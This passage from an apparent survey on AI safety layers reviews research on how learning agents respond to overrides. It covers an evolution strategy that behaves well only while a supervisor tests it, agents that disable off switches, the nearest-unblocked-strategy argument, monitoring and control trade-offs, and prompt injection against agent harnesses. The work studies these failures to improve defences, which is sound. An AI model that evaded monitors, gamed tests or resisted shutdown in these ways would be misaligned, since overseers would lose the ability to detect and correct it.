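$$Q(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over possible next states. Since $\mathcal{P}_A$ appears nowhere in it, the solution is the same with or without the layer. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same solution, because it also evaluates the future as if the agent's choices will be carried out.

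Empirical Sarsa has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. Its value estimates reflect future overrides, so states where the layer often intervenes lose value and the agent learns to avoid them. But it chooses its current action by comparing the values of executed actions, without accounting for the possibility that the layer might replace its choice.

The fourth algorithm was an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps variations that earn more reward, without tracking how individual actions lead to that reward. It favours policies that earn more by avoiding or misleading the layer, so it has both incentives.

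Virtual Sarsa ignores the safety layer even though it is an on-policy method. This contradicts researchers' earlier suspicion that off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, ignore the layer and on-policy ones, such as Sarsa, do not.

### A supervisor that tests the agent in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions in a three-state environment. In the first state, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10 percent of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, these earn 2 and 3. The agent can also abort anywhere, which earns −3.

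When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. The designers want the agent to choose the real task and complete it honestly.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm in 100 runs of ten million steps each, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules above, including the 10 percent chance of ending up in the other task.

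| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Real | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

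Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa got the lowest rewards because they ignored the supervisor. Each forced abort lowered the value they assigned to aborting but not the high value they assigned to exploiting the flaw, so they kept trying to exploit it. Empirical Sarsa learned that the real task led to aborts, so it mostly stayed in simulation, where no one supervised it.

The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well when the supervisor tests it and exploits the flaw when it is not being tested. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates until it is in a position to stop. The algorithm had no description of the supervisor and found the policy by trial and error, though it needed far more training than the other algorithms.

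They therefore regard Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa as arguably preferable, despite their poor rewards, because these agents' repeated attempts to exploit the flaw reveal it to the supervisor. But if somebody removed the supervisor, the agents would exploit the flaw successfully. Hamilton and colleagues' unpunished agents depended on their safety layer in much the same way, and broke the speed limit as soon as it was off.

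This makes it hard to avoid both dependence and circumvention. An agent that does not respond to overrides has no incentive to get around the layer, but also none to stop attempting what the layer forbids. An agent that does respond may learn to behave safely without the layer, or it may learn to pass the check while still doing the forbidden thing. The result depends on how closely the check matches the harm. A speed limit in a docking simulator matches it well. A test of behaviour in one situation is a weaker match when it is used as evidence about another, because training can produce an agent that passes the test but still causes harm in the other situation.

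### The off switch and the whisky

The same trade-off appeared in two small grid worlds that Leike and colleagues had designed in 2017. In one, the agent has to walk to a goal, and a supervisor has a 50 percent chance of stopping it permanently on the way unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky stands on the path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards most of the agent's moves are random, which makes the goal harder to reach.

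People would want an agent to leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky, but none of the four algorithms did both. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The results for Virtual Sarsa were less clear because its individual runs fluctuated between strategies in the off-switch task.

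In both tasks, something changes the agent's actions, and each algorithm either accounts for such changes or does not. So an agent that fails to account for its off switch also fails to account for damage that stops it from acting as it intends.

Designers can sometimes get both behaviours by treating the two changes differently. If the training data record the move the agent chose while drunk, rather than the random move that replaced it, the bad results count against drinking. A Q-learning agent would then learn to avoid the whisky but could still ignore the off switch. The designers must know in advance which changes are legitimate oversight and which are damage. This approach also works only if the change depends only on the current state and the agent's choice in it, which rules out a supervisor like the one that tested the agent in simulation.

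### From tables to language models

The proofs show that it is possible to train an agent not to respond to a safety layer. They apply to algorithms that store a table with a separate value for every combination of state and action, and they require the agent to keep carrying out every action in every state indefinitely. A neural network has no such table, and training it on one situation also changes its behaviour in others.

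The second requirement is especially hard for a safety layer to meet. If a layer always blocks an action, the agent never executes it and never learns its value. Orseau and Armstrong dealt with this by making interruptions uncertain at first and raising their probability toward 1 over time. In the experiment with the supervisor, the agents sometimes acted at random, so the exploit occasionally got through. A layer that must never let a dangerous action through cannot give the agent this experience.

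Language models can fit the same formal framework. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process in which each action is choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word). For an agent that uses tools, an action could also be a request to run a command, and a harness that refuses or changes the request would correspond to $\mathcal{P}_A$.

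Language models, however, are usually trained with different learning algorithms. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and the older, simpler REINFORCE, which directly raise the probability of outputs that led to high reward. In an appendix, Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE on a task with three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1, where the layer tended to execute whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best two and earned −0.54, less than any of the others. Langlois and Everitt note that it behaves differently from every other algorithm they analysed, and they left a full account to future work. Their main results therefore do not establish which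 incentives a language model trained with policy-gradient methods would have.

What a model learns from being blocked probably depends heavily on how developers handle blocked actions in the training data. Suppose a model requests something forbidden, the harness refuses, and the model fails its task and gets a low reward. A policy-gradient update that counts this against the request will make similar requests less likely. It will favour a harmful alternative that the layer misses as much as a harmless one, if both lead to high reward. Q-learning avoids this by assigning the result to the action actually executed.

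In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) train simulated drones with a version of PPO that leaves out the steps under a supervisor's control when it adjusts the policy's action choices. The agent gets neither credit nor blame for actions it did not execute, which should remove the direct pressure to choose actions that avoid an override. But steps before the takeover still count, and their estimated value includes what happened during it, so an agent could still learn to steer away from places where overrides are common. The experiment did not test this, because the interruptions in training came at random times that the agent could not influence.

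Conrad and colleagues instead studied what happens when the agent gets control back. Their policies have a memory that summarizes the flight so far, and an override fills it with the results of manoeuvres the policy did not choose. This raised the risk of a collision afterwards, even when the override had been safe. They redesigned the network to take account of which actions a supervisor had replaced and what the policy had originally proposed. The best version had 74 percent fewer collisions after interruptions than a standard network. An agent may therefore need to know about past overrides to recover from them, even if its designers do not want it to plan around future ones.

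Language models also have trouble with interruptions. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models during long mathematics and programming problems or changed the problem partway through. Performance fell by up to 60 percent when new information arrived late in the reasoning. Under time pressure, some models abandoned their reasoning and gave wrong answers. These are failures of robustness, and the study did not measure whether models learn to avoid or prevent interruptions.

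Agents also differ in when they can adapt. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent in *Discovering Agents* as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a reinforcement learner combined with its training process is usually an agent, but the finished policy is not, because it no longer changes. A trained drone controller, for example, will not work out a response to a new safety layer. A language model can do so to some extent without further training, since it can read an error message or a description of the layer and change its plan. Proofs about the policy reached when training converges do not cover plans the model forms during a task.

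Kenton and colleagues also question the diagrams that Langlois and Everitt used to identify incentives. Such diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing the agent's surroundings do not respond to other parts of the system. A layer that developers keep revising in response to the agent's behaviour would break this condition. The proofs about Q-learning do not rely on the diagrams, but they assume a fixed layer.

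Current guidance focuses on preventing agents from tampering with override mechanisms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. It also recommends that whoever controls the environment undo the agent's effects when necessary. Anderson also required a tamper-proof mechanism. Such a mechanism would stop an agent from disabling its off switch, but the agent could still avoid places where people might use the switch or behave well only during tests.

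## The argument that a capable AI finds what the rules leave open

The evolution strategy in Langlois and Everitt's experiment found a way past its supervisor by trial and error. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued, in a group of articles written around 2016 for the reference website Arbital, that designers should expect this from any capable AI that they control by forbidding particular behaviours. His argument is one of the main reasons to doubt that an enforcement layer can hold back an AI much more capable than the people who wrote the layer's policy.

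### Forbidding the best plan leaves the next best

Yudkowsky treats an agent as a search. The agent considers the plans it can think of, scores each by how well the result would meet its goal, and carries out the plan with the highest score. If $A$ is the set of plans it can think of and $U(x)$ is the score of plan $x$, the agent chooses

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in A} U(x).$$

If people forbid a set of plans $F$, the agent chooses from what remains:

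$$x^*_F = \arg\max_{x \in A \setminus F} U(x).$$

The rules shrink the set of allowed plans but don't change $U$. Whatever made a forbidden plan score well probably makes similar plans score well too, so the best plan still allowed may be almost the same as the forbidden one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* is named after this effect.

Suppose a company has 200 open complaints on Monday and scores an AI assistant only on how few are open on Friday. The assistant thinks of four plans.

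| Plan | Complaints open on Friday |
|---|---|
| Close every complaint | 0 |
| Send every customer a stock apology, then close the complaint | 5 |
| Relabel complaints as general enquiries | 20 |
| Solve the customers' problems | 70 |

The company wants the last plan, solving customers' problems, which has the worst score. The company forbids closing a complaint without a reply, so the assistant sends stock apologies. The company then forbids closing a complaint until the customer confirms that the problem is solved, so the assistant relabels complaints instead. It starts solving problems only after a third rule forbids relabelling. The assistant never breaks a rule or malfunctions.

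If $x_0$ is the intended plan, the rules work only if they cover every plan that scores higher:

$$\{x \in A : U(x) > U(x_0)\} \subseteq F.$$

The set $A$ grows as the AI becomes more capable, so an upgrade may make today's rules insufficient. A later version of the assistant might think of offering customers a voucher for confirming that their problem is solved. If this plan left 30 complaints open, it would beat the intended plan without breaking any of the three rules.

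Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It starts by doing useful chores, but as it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a 100-point penalty for any outcome they classify as the AI administering heroin. A slightly smarter version prefers cocaine. When they penalize every drug on the prohibited list, it considers inventing a new one, and later an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Between these episodes, the AI goes back to its chores and the problem seems solved.

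In his notation, the AI's preferences $U_i$ lead to a bad plan $X_i$, and the programmers add a penalty $P_i$ to get new preferences $U_{i+1}$. The AI behaves acceptably until its range of options expands, then settles on a plan $X_{i+1}$ that differs from $X_i$ just enough to avoid the penalty. The process ends when the AI is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose from a list of approved kinds of plan, instead of from every conceivable plan that isn't explicitly forbidden. This is the deny-by-default rule from computer security. In the example, the company could allow only refunds, replacements and corrected bills, which would rule out the voucher. But the assistant then could not propose a good plan that nobody had listed, such as fixing a faulty setting that caused half of the complaints.

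### When to expect the problem

The argument applies only to an AI that chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which a plan similar to the forbidden one can succeed for the same reason. The AI also has to work in a domain too complicated for people to list all the alternatives. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same purpose. Outside such simple games, a designer usually cannot check every alternative.

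The last condition is that people cannot state exactly what they value in the domain. Chess is complicated, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they do not have to keep adding rules about which positions count as winning. The harm that a ground-collision avoidance system is meant to prevent is about as easy to define. No simple measurement shows whether a company has treated its customers well, so the complaints assistant meets this condition as well as the other two.

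Some evidence comes from people. When a government bans a profitable practice, businesses often move to the most similar practice that is still legal. An early example from AI is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required some ships to stay in the rear as fuel tenders, and allowed damaged ships to trade places with them. Human players had made this trade only in desperation. Eurisko's design used warships as tenders, so that fresh warships could replace damaged ones. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to slow the exchange. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one used by a design in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

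Learning agents exploit flawed scores in a similar way. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of arguments that AI will seize power, cites an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). An agent that was supposed to water tomatoes was scored on how few unwatered tomatoes were visible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

These cases show that the effect is real, but not that every advanced AI will have the problem. In comments on the Arbital article, the researcher Paul Christiano agreed that it would be hopeless to maximize a goal while excluding bad solutions one at a time. He took this as a reason not to build such a system, and expected sensible developers to reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about whether advanced agents would end up maximizing something over a rich set of options. He expected such agents to do so even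 if their designers started from a different idea, such as having the AI do what its overseers would approve of.

### The non-adversarial principle

If rules cannot reliably defeat a search for harmful plans, designers can instead avoid running that search. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes that designers never put an AI and its operators in conflict. Suppose developers disconnect an AI from the Internet, but the AI would still try to get online if it could. They are then running a search for ways to reach the Internet and relying on it to find nothing. Yudkowsky objects to this even if the search fails. The developers can block only the routes they have thought of, so they have little basis for confidence that no others remain. Anderson's study made a similar point about tiger teams.

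Yudkowsky also thinks such a design is wasteful, because the developers chose to build a computation that works against them. He compares it to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* ranks three approaches. Directing means building an AI that wants to do the right thing, so that it would use Internet access well if it had it. Limiting means building an AI that does not think or act in areas where its developers have not finished aligning it, so that it would ignore a new Internet connection until somebody approved its use. Opposing means trying to stop an AI from doing something it would otherwise do. Yudkowsky wants developers to rely on directing and limiting, with opposing only as a fallback.

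A list of approved actions limits an AI's planning if the AI considers only those actions. An enforcement layer that applies the same list in the harness rejects any other action the AI attempts, but the AI can keep looking for alternatives. Yudkowsky's case for approved lists is mainly about the AI's planning, so it gives less support to a list that exists only in the harness.

Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* is a way to find designs whose safety depends on opposing the AI. Developers imagine that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If the result would be a disaster, they should treat that as a bug, even if they do not expect the AI to gain such power. Yudkowsky compares this to a rocket whose software would crash and blow up the engines if four planets aligned. NASA engineers would fix the software even if the next alignment was a hundred years away,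 because the failure would reveal a more general flaw.

A design that relied only on a Simplex layer would fail the test, since the layer's guarantee holds only if no command reaches the machine by another path. A plan for programmers to watch for sudden gains in an AI's abilities and press a pause button would also fail, because it works only if the programmers can react in time. Yudkowsky would have the AI detect such gains itself and pause until somebody approves them.

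Christiano doubted that every form of the test was necessary. He considered it very ambitious to require a system to remain safe when only one of its parts became all-knowing. He did not expect large differences in power to develop unnoticed, and thought that designers could say fairly precisely how large a difference would be safe. Engineers similarly design a bridge for a rated load plus a margin, not for an infinite weight. The comparison supports his view only if people can measure an AI's abilities about as well as engineers can measure a load.

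Yudkowsky still wants the enforcement layer. He compares it to the concrete containment shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, while still trying to prevent a meltdown. He would keep an AI under development off the Internet however safe its design seemed. Isolated hardware, such as that proposed in the Guillotine design, would be another fallback. If the AI did try to escape, its developers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions had failed, so the layer is useful as an alarm as well as a barrier.

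Nobody knows how to build an AI that fully satisfies the principle, and Yudkowsky calls this a major open problem. One example is an AI that has to fetch coffee and has an off switch. If its designers give it the goal of having an off switch, it may try to make sure that nobody presses the switch. If the goal is for the switch to be pressed whenever people want to press it, the AI has a reason to influence what people want. If the goal is to shut down when somebody presses the switch, the AI may first build another program to get the coffee. In each case, the rule is part of the AI's own goals, and the AI still finds the nearest unblocked strategy around it.

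One partial answer is training that removes the incentive to resist, as Q-learning does under certain assumptions. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky also suggests aiming for an AI that leaves safety measures alone, because one with the goal of making them work might try to improve them in ways nobody intended. But an AI that is indifferent to a safety measure in its own code may leave it out when it rewrites that code.

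### Making the harmful plan cost more

The pseudonymous writer titotal (2022) argues in *Chaining the evil genie* that Yudkowsky's story of endless patches does not show that adding rules is futile. In a typical discussion, somebody proposes a goal for an AI, and a critic describes a catastrophe that satisfies it to the letter. The first person adds a constraint, the critic finds another loophole, and this continues until everyone gives up. Giving up makes sense only if the chance of an AI takeover stays high however many constraints people add. If each constraint lowers that chance, say from 99 percent to 90 and then to 80, adding constraints is more like debugging.

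For titotal, the important question is how difficult each loophole is to use. A trained runner might finish a marathon, but almost certainly not in under two hours with broken legs. Suppose an AI needs ability $X$ to take over the world without constraints and a greater ability $Y$ to do it with them. Enough constraints could push $Y$ far above $X$. Since more capable AIs are harder to build, early AIs would probably fall short of $Y$.

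The constraints also only have to make a takeover a worse option for the AI than the intended route, not an impossible one, because for most goals a takeover is only a means to an end. In the complaints example, the company could subtract one point for every complaint that is still open or was closed without a solution. Closing all 200 without solving any would then score −200, and solving the customers' problems would score −70. The assistant would choose the intended plan, even though it could still close every complaint.

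titotal proposes three kinds of constraint to make takeover unattractive as well as difficult. A limit on the goal, such as a maximum number of paperclips, removes most of what an AI could gain from taking over. A time limit rules out plans that need decades of secret preparation. A ban on causing human deaths does not have to be perfect, because subjugating humanity without killing anyone would be far harder than doing so with killing allowed. Each constraint has loopholes, but a plan that gets around one is likely to violate another. In titotal's combined example, an AI is told to make at most a million paperclips within a year for under $10,000, without killing anyone or substantially shortening lives.

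Limiting the AI's goal does not reliably limit the scale of its plans. If the AI maximizes the probability of having made one paperclip, it may prefer an enormous project that raises the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999. titotal suggests asking instead for a probability above some threshold. Both a modest plan and the enormous one would meet that threshold, so it gives the AI no reason to choose the modest one. The limits on time and money do more to prevent the enormous project.

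A penalty also works only if the company can recognize the behaviour it penalizes. It can subtract a point for a false closure only if it can tell that the closure was false, and a customer who accepted a voucher has confirmed that the problem is solved. titotal's reply is to target steps that a takeover needs and the intended task does not, such as disabling the military. This works for a paperclip factory, but it works less well for an assistant whose harmful and honest plans involve the same steps, or for an AI that has to plan over many years and would be much less useful under a strict time limit.

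titotal claims less than the title of the post might suggest. The argument concerns how to specify a safe goal, and leaves open how to make an AI adopt it. It also concerns the survival of humanity, and titotal accepts that a constrained AI could still harm many people. Within those limits, it is a good argument for enforcement layers. A layer that blocks most routes raises the ability an AI needs, even if someone can always imagine a route that remains.

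### Learning what the rules are for

Armstrong, who worked with Orseau on safe interruptibility, has suggested that an AI could treat each rule added to correct its behavior as evidence of what people want. For example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. After a few such rules, a person would realize that the designers don't want the robot to break any vases. Armstrong proposed that an AI should learn to draw the same kind of conclusion. With enough varied examples, it might infer restrictions very different from the ones people had written down, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

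Some generalization is unavoidable, since even the rule about white vases has to apply in every room and in any lighting. For the complaints assistant, the three rules together imply that the company wants its customers' problems solved, so an assistant that understood this would reject the voucher plan without needing a fourth rule. Armstrong was unsure whether the idea would work, and worried that an AI might learn to manipulate the people giving the examples.

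The Arbital article is more pessimistic. People can say "poisonous" in one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated shape. Human values may be similarly complicated. If so, examples labelled by people would leave many bad options uncovered, and a search for high scores would tend to find them.

Language models have made Armstrong's idea more plausible, because they learn human concepts from text before anybody gives them rules. Thorstad tested this with a well-known scenario in which a superintelligent AI, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with that goal, and asked whether it would do the same. Although nobody had forbidden the plan, GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its aim would be to reduce suffering. Patches might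 therefore need only to point to a concept that the model already has, which takes far less information than describing human values from scratch.

But a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. A model gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do in a long task where the forbidden plan would improve its score. Learning the intent behind patches would undermine Yudkowsky's argument only if it also changed the AI's choices. If the AI inferred the intent and still maximized the old score, it would just be better at predicting which of its plans people would try to block.

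### Limiting options as well as motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made the most developed case for enforcement layers. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes control of an AI's motivations from control of its options, which includes enforcement layers. In an earlier essay in the same series, he argues that AI safety researchers have focused too much on two extremes, an AI that can be trusted with unlimited power and an AI that is contained even if its motives are as bad as possible. Societies usually address both options and motivations, by making crime difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

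To show how the approaches interact, Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning one that seeks power in ways its developers did not intend, with its best alternative. Let $p$ be the AI's estimate of the chance that the rogue option succeeds, $G$ the value it places on success, and $C$ how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed. Let $L$ be how much it dislikes failing, and $S$ the value of the best alternative. A simple version of his framework is that the AI goes rogue if

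$$p\,(G - C) - (1-p)\,L > S.$$

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50 percent chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and live on the run. Suppose $G = 10$, $C = 2$, $L = 10$ and $S = 1$. The left side is then −1, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above about 61 percent. Better security could therefore keep her honest without making theft impossible.

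The result depends heavily on $G$. If success were worth 1,000 to her instead of 10, she would steal whenever her chance of success was above about 1.1 percent, and the company would need nearly perfect security. So titotal's limits on goals matter to anyone who builds an enforcement layer, because a layer that stops 95 percent of attempts might deter an AI with modest aims but not one with enormous aims.

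The classic argument for AI takeover assumes that a superintelligent AI could succeed easily and in many ways. In that case, $p$ is close to 1 and the fear of failure hardly matters. The AI can also choose the route it dislikes least, so $C$ is small. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that the nearest unblocked strategy is also most worrying under this condition. If an AI refuses to lie but has a hundred ways to take over, some of them probably involve no lying. If it has only a few ways, the same refusal might rule out all of them. A layer that closes most routes can therefore make an AI's imperfect scruples more effective.

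Carlsmith prefers scruples that work as filters. An honest person checks that an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action possible. A slightly wrong concept of honesty may be good enough for this, just as an image classifier can recognize most cats without seeing cats exactly as people do. Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing another goal as hard as it can will still favour plans that only just pass the filter, which puts pressure on its boundaries. He also thinks that a filter should not be absolute, because an AI that avoided even the slightest risk of dishonesty might be useless. But an AI that gave honesty too little weight would lie when the stakes were high.

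For option control, the main obstacle is what Carlsmith calls superhuman strategies. People may be unable to think of such a strategy in advance, or to recognize it as harmful while the AI is carrying it out. Recognizing harm is usually easier than anticipating it, so monitoring an AI's actions has an advantage over trying to close every route beforehand. But monitoring is often too expensive to apply to everything. If overseers check one action in a thousand at random, and an AI needs only five harmful actions, the chance that they check none of the five is

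$$0.999^5 \approx 99.5\%.$$

If it needs a thousand harmful actions, the chance falls to about 37 percent, but the overseers might still respond too late. A reference monitor avoids the sampling problem because it checks every action, although it can usually run only simple checks.

Carlsmith therefore thinks that limiting options is most promising for AIs near the human level. People can anticipate or detect more of the strategies available to such systems, and the systems could still be useful enough to help make their successors safe. For a full superintelligence, he recommends a lot of scepticism about any approach that requires a robust barrier, unless people already have trustworthy, better-than-human AI help. He wants developers to rely on barriers only temporarily, while they learn how to control what AIs want.

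Yudkowsky and Carlsmith both want good motives and barriers together, and both doubt that barriers alone can contain a superintelligence. They differ mainly on whether developers can sensibly run an AI that might be working against them. Yudkowsky regards the need to contain such an AI as evidence that the design has already failed. Carlsmith considers running one dangerous but expects that developers may have to do so with early systems, whose motives they will not yet be able to verify.

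### The premises that decide the matter

Much depends on how far the AI searches. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 gets past the layer, does harm and scores higher than the intended plan, and that the AI draws $n$ plans at random. The chance that it finds at least one such plan is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n.$$

This probability is about 0.1 percent for 10 plans, 63 percent for 10,000 and more than 99.99 percent for 100,000. Real planning is not random, so the figures only illustrate how the same rules could seem sound for a weak system and fail for a stronger one. An AI may also be able to find a harmful plan but never consider it, which is why Carlsmith treats considering rogue options as a separate condition. Training can also search much further than a single planning session, and the policy it produces may not need to search at all.

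An AI without a model of the safety layer has to find gaps by trial and error, and each blocked attempt can leave a record for its operators. If it has an accurate model, it can discard plans that would fail before attempting them. The operators might then see no blocked requests and conclude that the AI is behaving well. An AI that is good at explaining its observations will tend to discover its safety measures, because they are part of the world. This makes it hard to build an AI that never thinks about them, which Arbital lists as one way to satisfy the non-adversarial principle.

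Finally, even a thorough search is harmless if the permitted plans score highest. Many arguments that forbidden plans will score higher rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is often useful but denies that agents will therefore seek it whatever the consequences. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AIs will care so little about such things that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

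Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that seems to support the stronger claim. The theorem is roughly that if one action keeps more options open than another, it is the better choice under most ways of distributing rewards among the possible states. Shutdown leaves an agent with no options, so avoiding it is better under most distributions. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland would then be better under most distributions. Either developers could remove the danger by offering AIs a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

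This is a strong objection to predicting catastrophe from a count of possible goals, but it does not show that any particular AI is safe. It also barely applies to smaller harms. The complaints assistant preferred closing complaints to solving them because the company's score rated 0 open complaints better than 70. It had no use for power and was not trying to avoid shutdown.

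## Today's software agents checked against operating-system protections

An AI that looks for the nearest unblocked strategy can use only what its surroundings leave open. In 2026, two groups of researchers compared current software agents with operating systems to see what those surroundings block. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (May) examined personal assistants, and *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October) examined coding agents. Both found large gaps, but they disagree about which part of an agent corresponds to which part of an operating system.

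### How an agent acts

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains how Claude models work with a harness, and other agents work in much the same way. The developer gives the model a list of tools that describes what each one does and what inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and inputs. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and either makes another request or gives its final answer.

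Tools range from narrow ones, such as a weather lookup, to very broad ones, such as a shell. Coding agents usually have a shell, which runs almost any command a person could type.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness combines the assistant's standing instructions, its notes about the user, the descriptions of its tools and the user's request into one text. The model requests the forecast, and the harness fetches it and appends it to the text. The model then requests the tool that writes the spreadsheet.

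By now, the instructions, the request and the weather service's reply are all in one text, and current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. If the reply included an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, the model might output a request to do so. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The harness could still block that action, because the reply doesn't change the harness's code.

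### Two versions of the analogy

In the two studies, the runtime is the program that runs the agent, including the harness. A skill is a package of written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with programs attached.

| Part of the agent | *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Untrusted user | Processor |
| Text the model reads | Memory | Part of the processor |
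| Runtime | Kernel | The operating system itself |
| Tools | System calls | System calls |
| Skills | Programs | Installable packages |
| Saved files | Disk storage | File system |

If we treat the model as an operating-system user, the main question is whether the runtime restrains it. A good kernel enforces its restrictions whether users are careless, deceived or hostile. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* therefore assumes that an attacker can make the model output anything, much as Anderson's panel planned for a malicious user.

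If an agent is itself an operating system, we need to ask what internal protections it has. Li and colleagues count an agent as an operating system if it shares the machine's resources among several activities, controls access to them through a fixed interface, and keeps information that shapes later sessions. Modern coding agents do all three, unlike chatbots, which do none.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that exposes only chosen files, programs and network addresses. Running the whole agent in a sandbox protects the rest of the machine, which is a large part of what a kernel is for. But inside the sandbox, a sentence from a web page can still lead to actions with the same authority as the user's own request. Similarly, running an old operating system without memory protection inside a simulated computer protects the real computer, but the programs inside can still overwrite each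 other.

"Ring 0" is another name for kernel mode. Li and colleagues use the term to mean that the agent gives whatever the model outputs the agent's full authority, which by default is that of the person who started the agent. The agent does not actually run in the processor's kernel mode, and the machine's operating system still limits it to what that person may do.

The comparison with a processor is somewhat strained because a processor follows the program it is given, whereas a model chooses the next step, which in an operating system is the job of a trusted part of the kernel. The comparison with a user fits better for an AI that might work against its overseers, because it treats the model as the party to restrain. The processor comparison is better for finding gaps, because it starts from everything an operating system has.

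### Four personal assistants

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and can connect to email, calendars and messaging apps. It appeared in November 2025 and within months had more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compares it with three similar systems: IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite; Nanobot, which keeps its core program small; and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

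The assistants were checked for nine protections that operating systems have. None had all nine, and two of the protections were missing or unreliable in every assistant.

| Protection | What the four assistants had |
|---|---|
| Separate memory for each program | None; all tools put their results in the same text |
| Separation of data from instructions | No reliable method exists for language models |
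| Sandbox | Whole agent in NemoClaw, some tools in IronClaw, optional in Nanobot, off by default in OpenClaw |
| Network limits | Broad in NemoClaw; a list of allowed addresses for tools in IronClaw |
| Permissions for each program | Limited; IronClaw has four broad ones |
| Narrow, fixed interface to the machine | Partial in NemoClaw, which makes some files read-only and keeps passwords out of reach |
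| Small trusted core | Nanobot, with a core loop of under 6,000 lines |
| Programming language that prevents memory errors | IronClaw's core |
| Logs that programs cannot alter | Mostly ordinary files that a skill or tool could overwrite |

They then tried 16 attacks on each assistant, delivered either as messages from another user or through a malicious skill. Before each attack, the researchers reset the assistant's machine to the same saved state. Monitoring software in the machine's kernel recorded what happened to files and network connections, so the results did not depend on the assistant's own report of what it had done. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

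| Assistant | Succeeded | Failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

NemoClaw's sandbox stopped five attacks, which were aimed at the agent's program files, its configuration, stored secrets and arbitrary web addresses. But all five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory succeeded, because they took place inside the sandbox. This supports Li and colleagues' point about an agent's interior. IronClaw's count is low partly because it has fewer features to attack.

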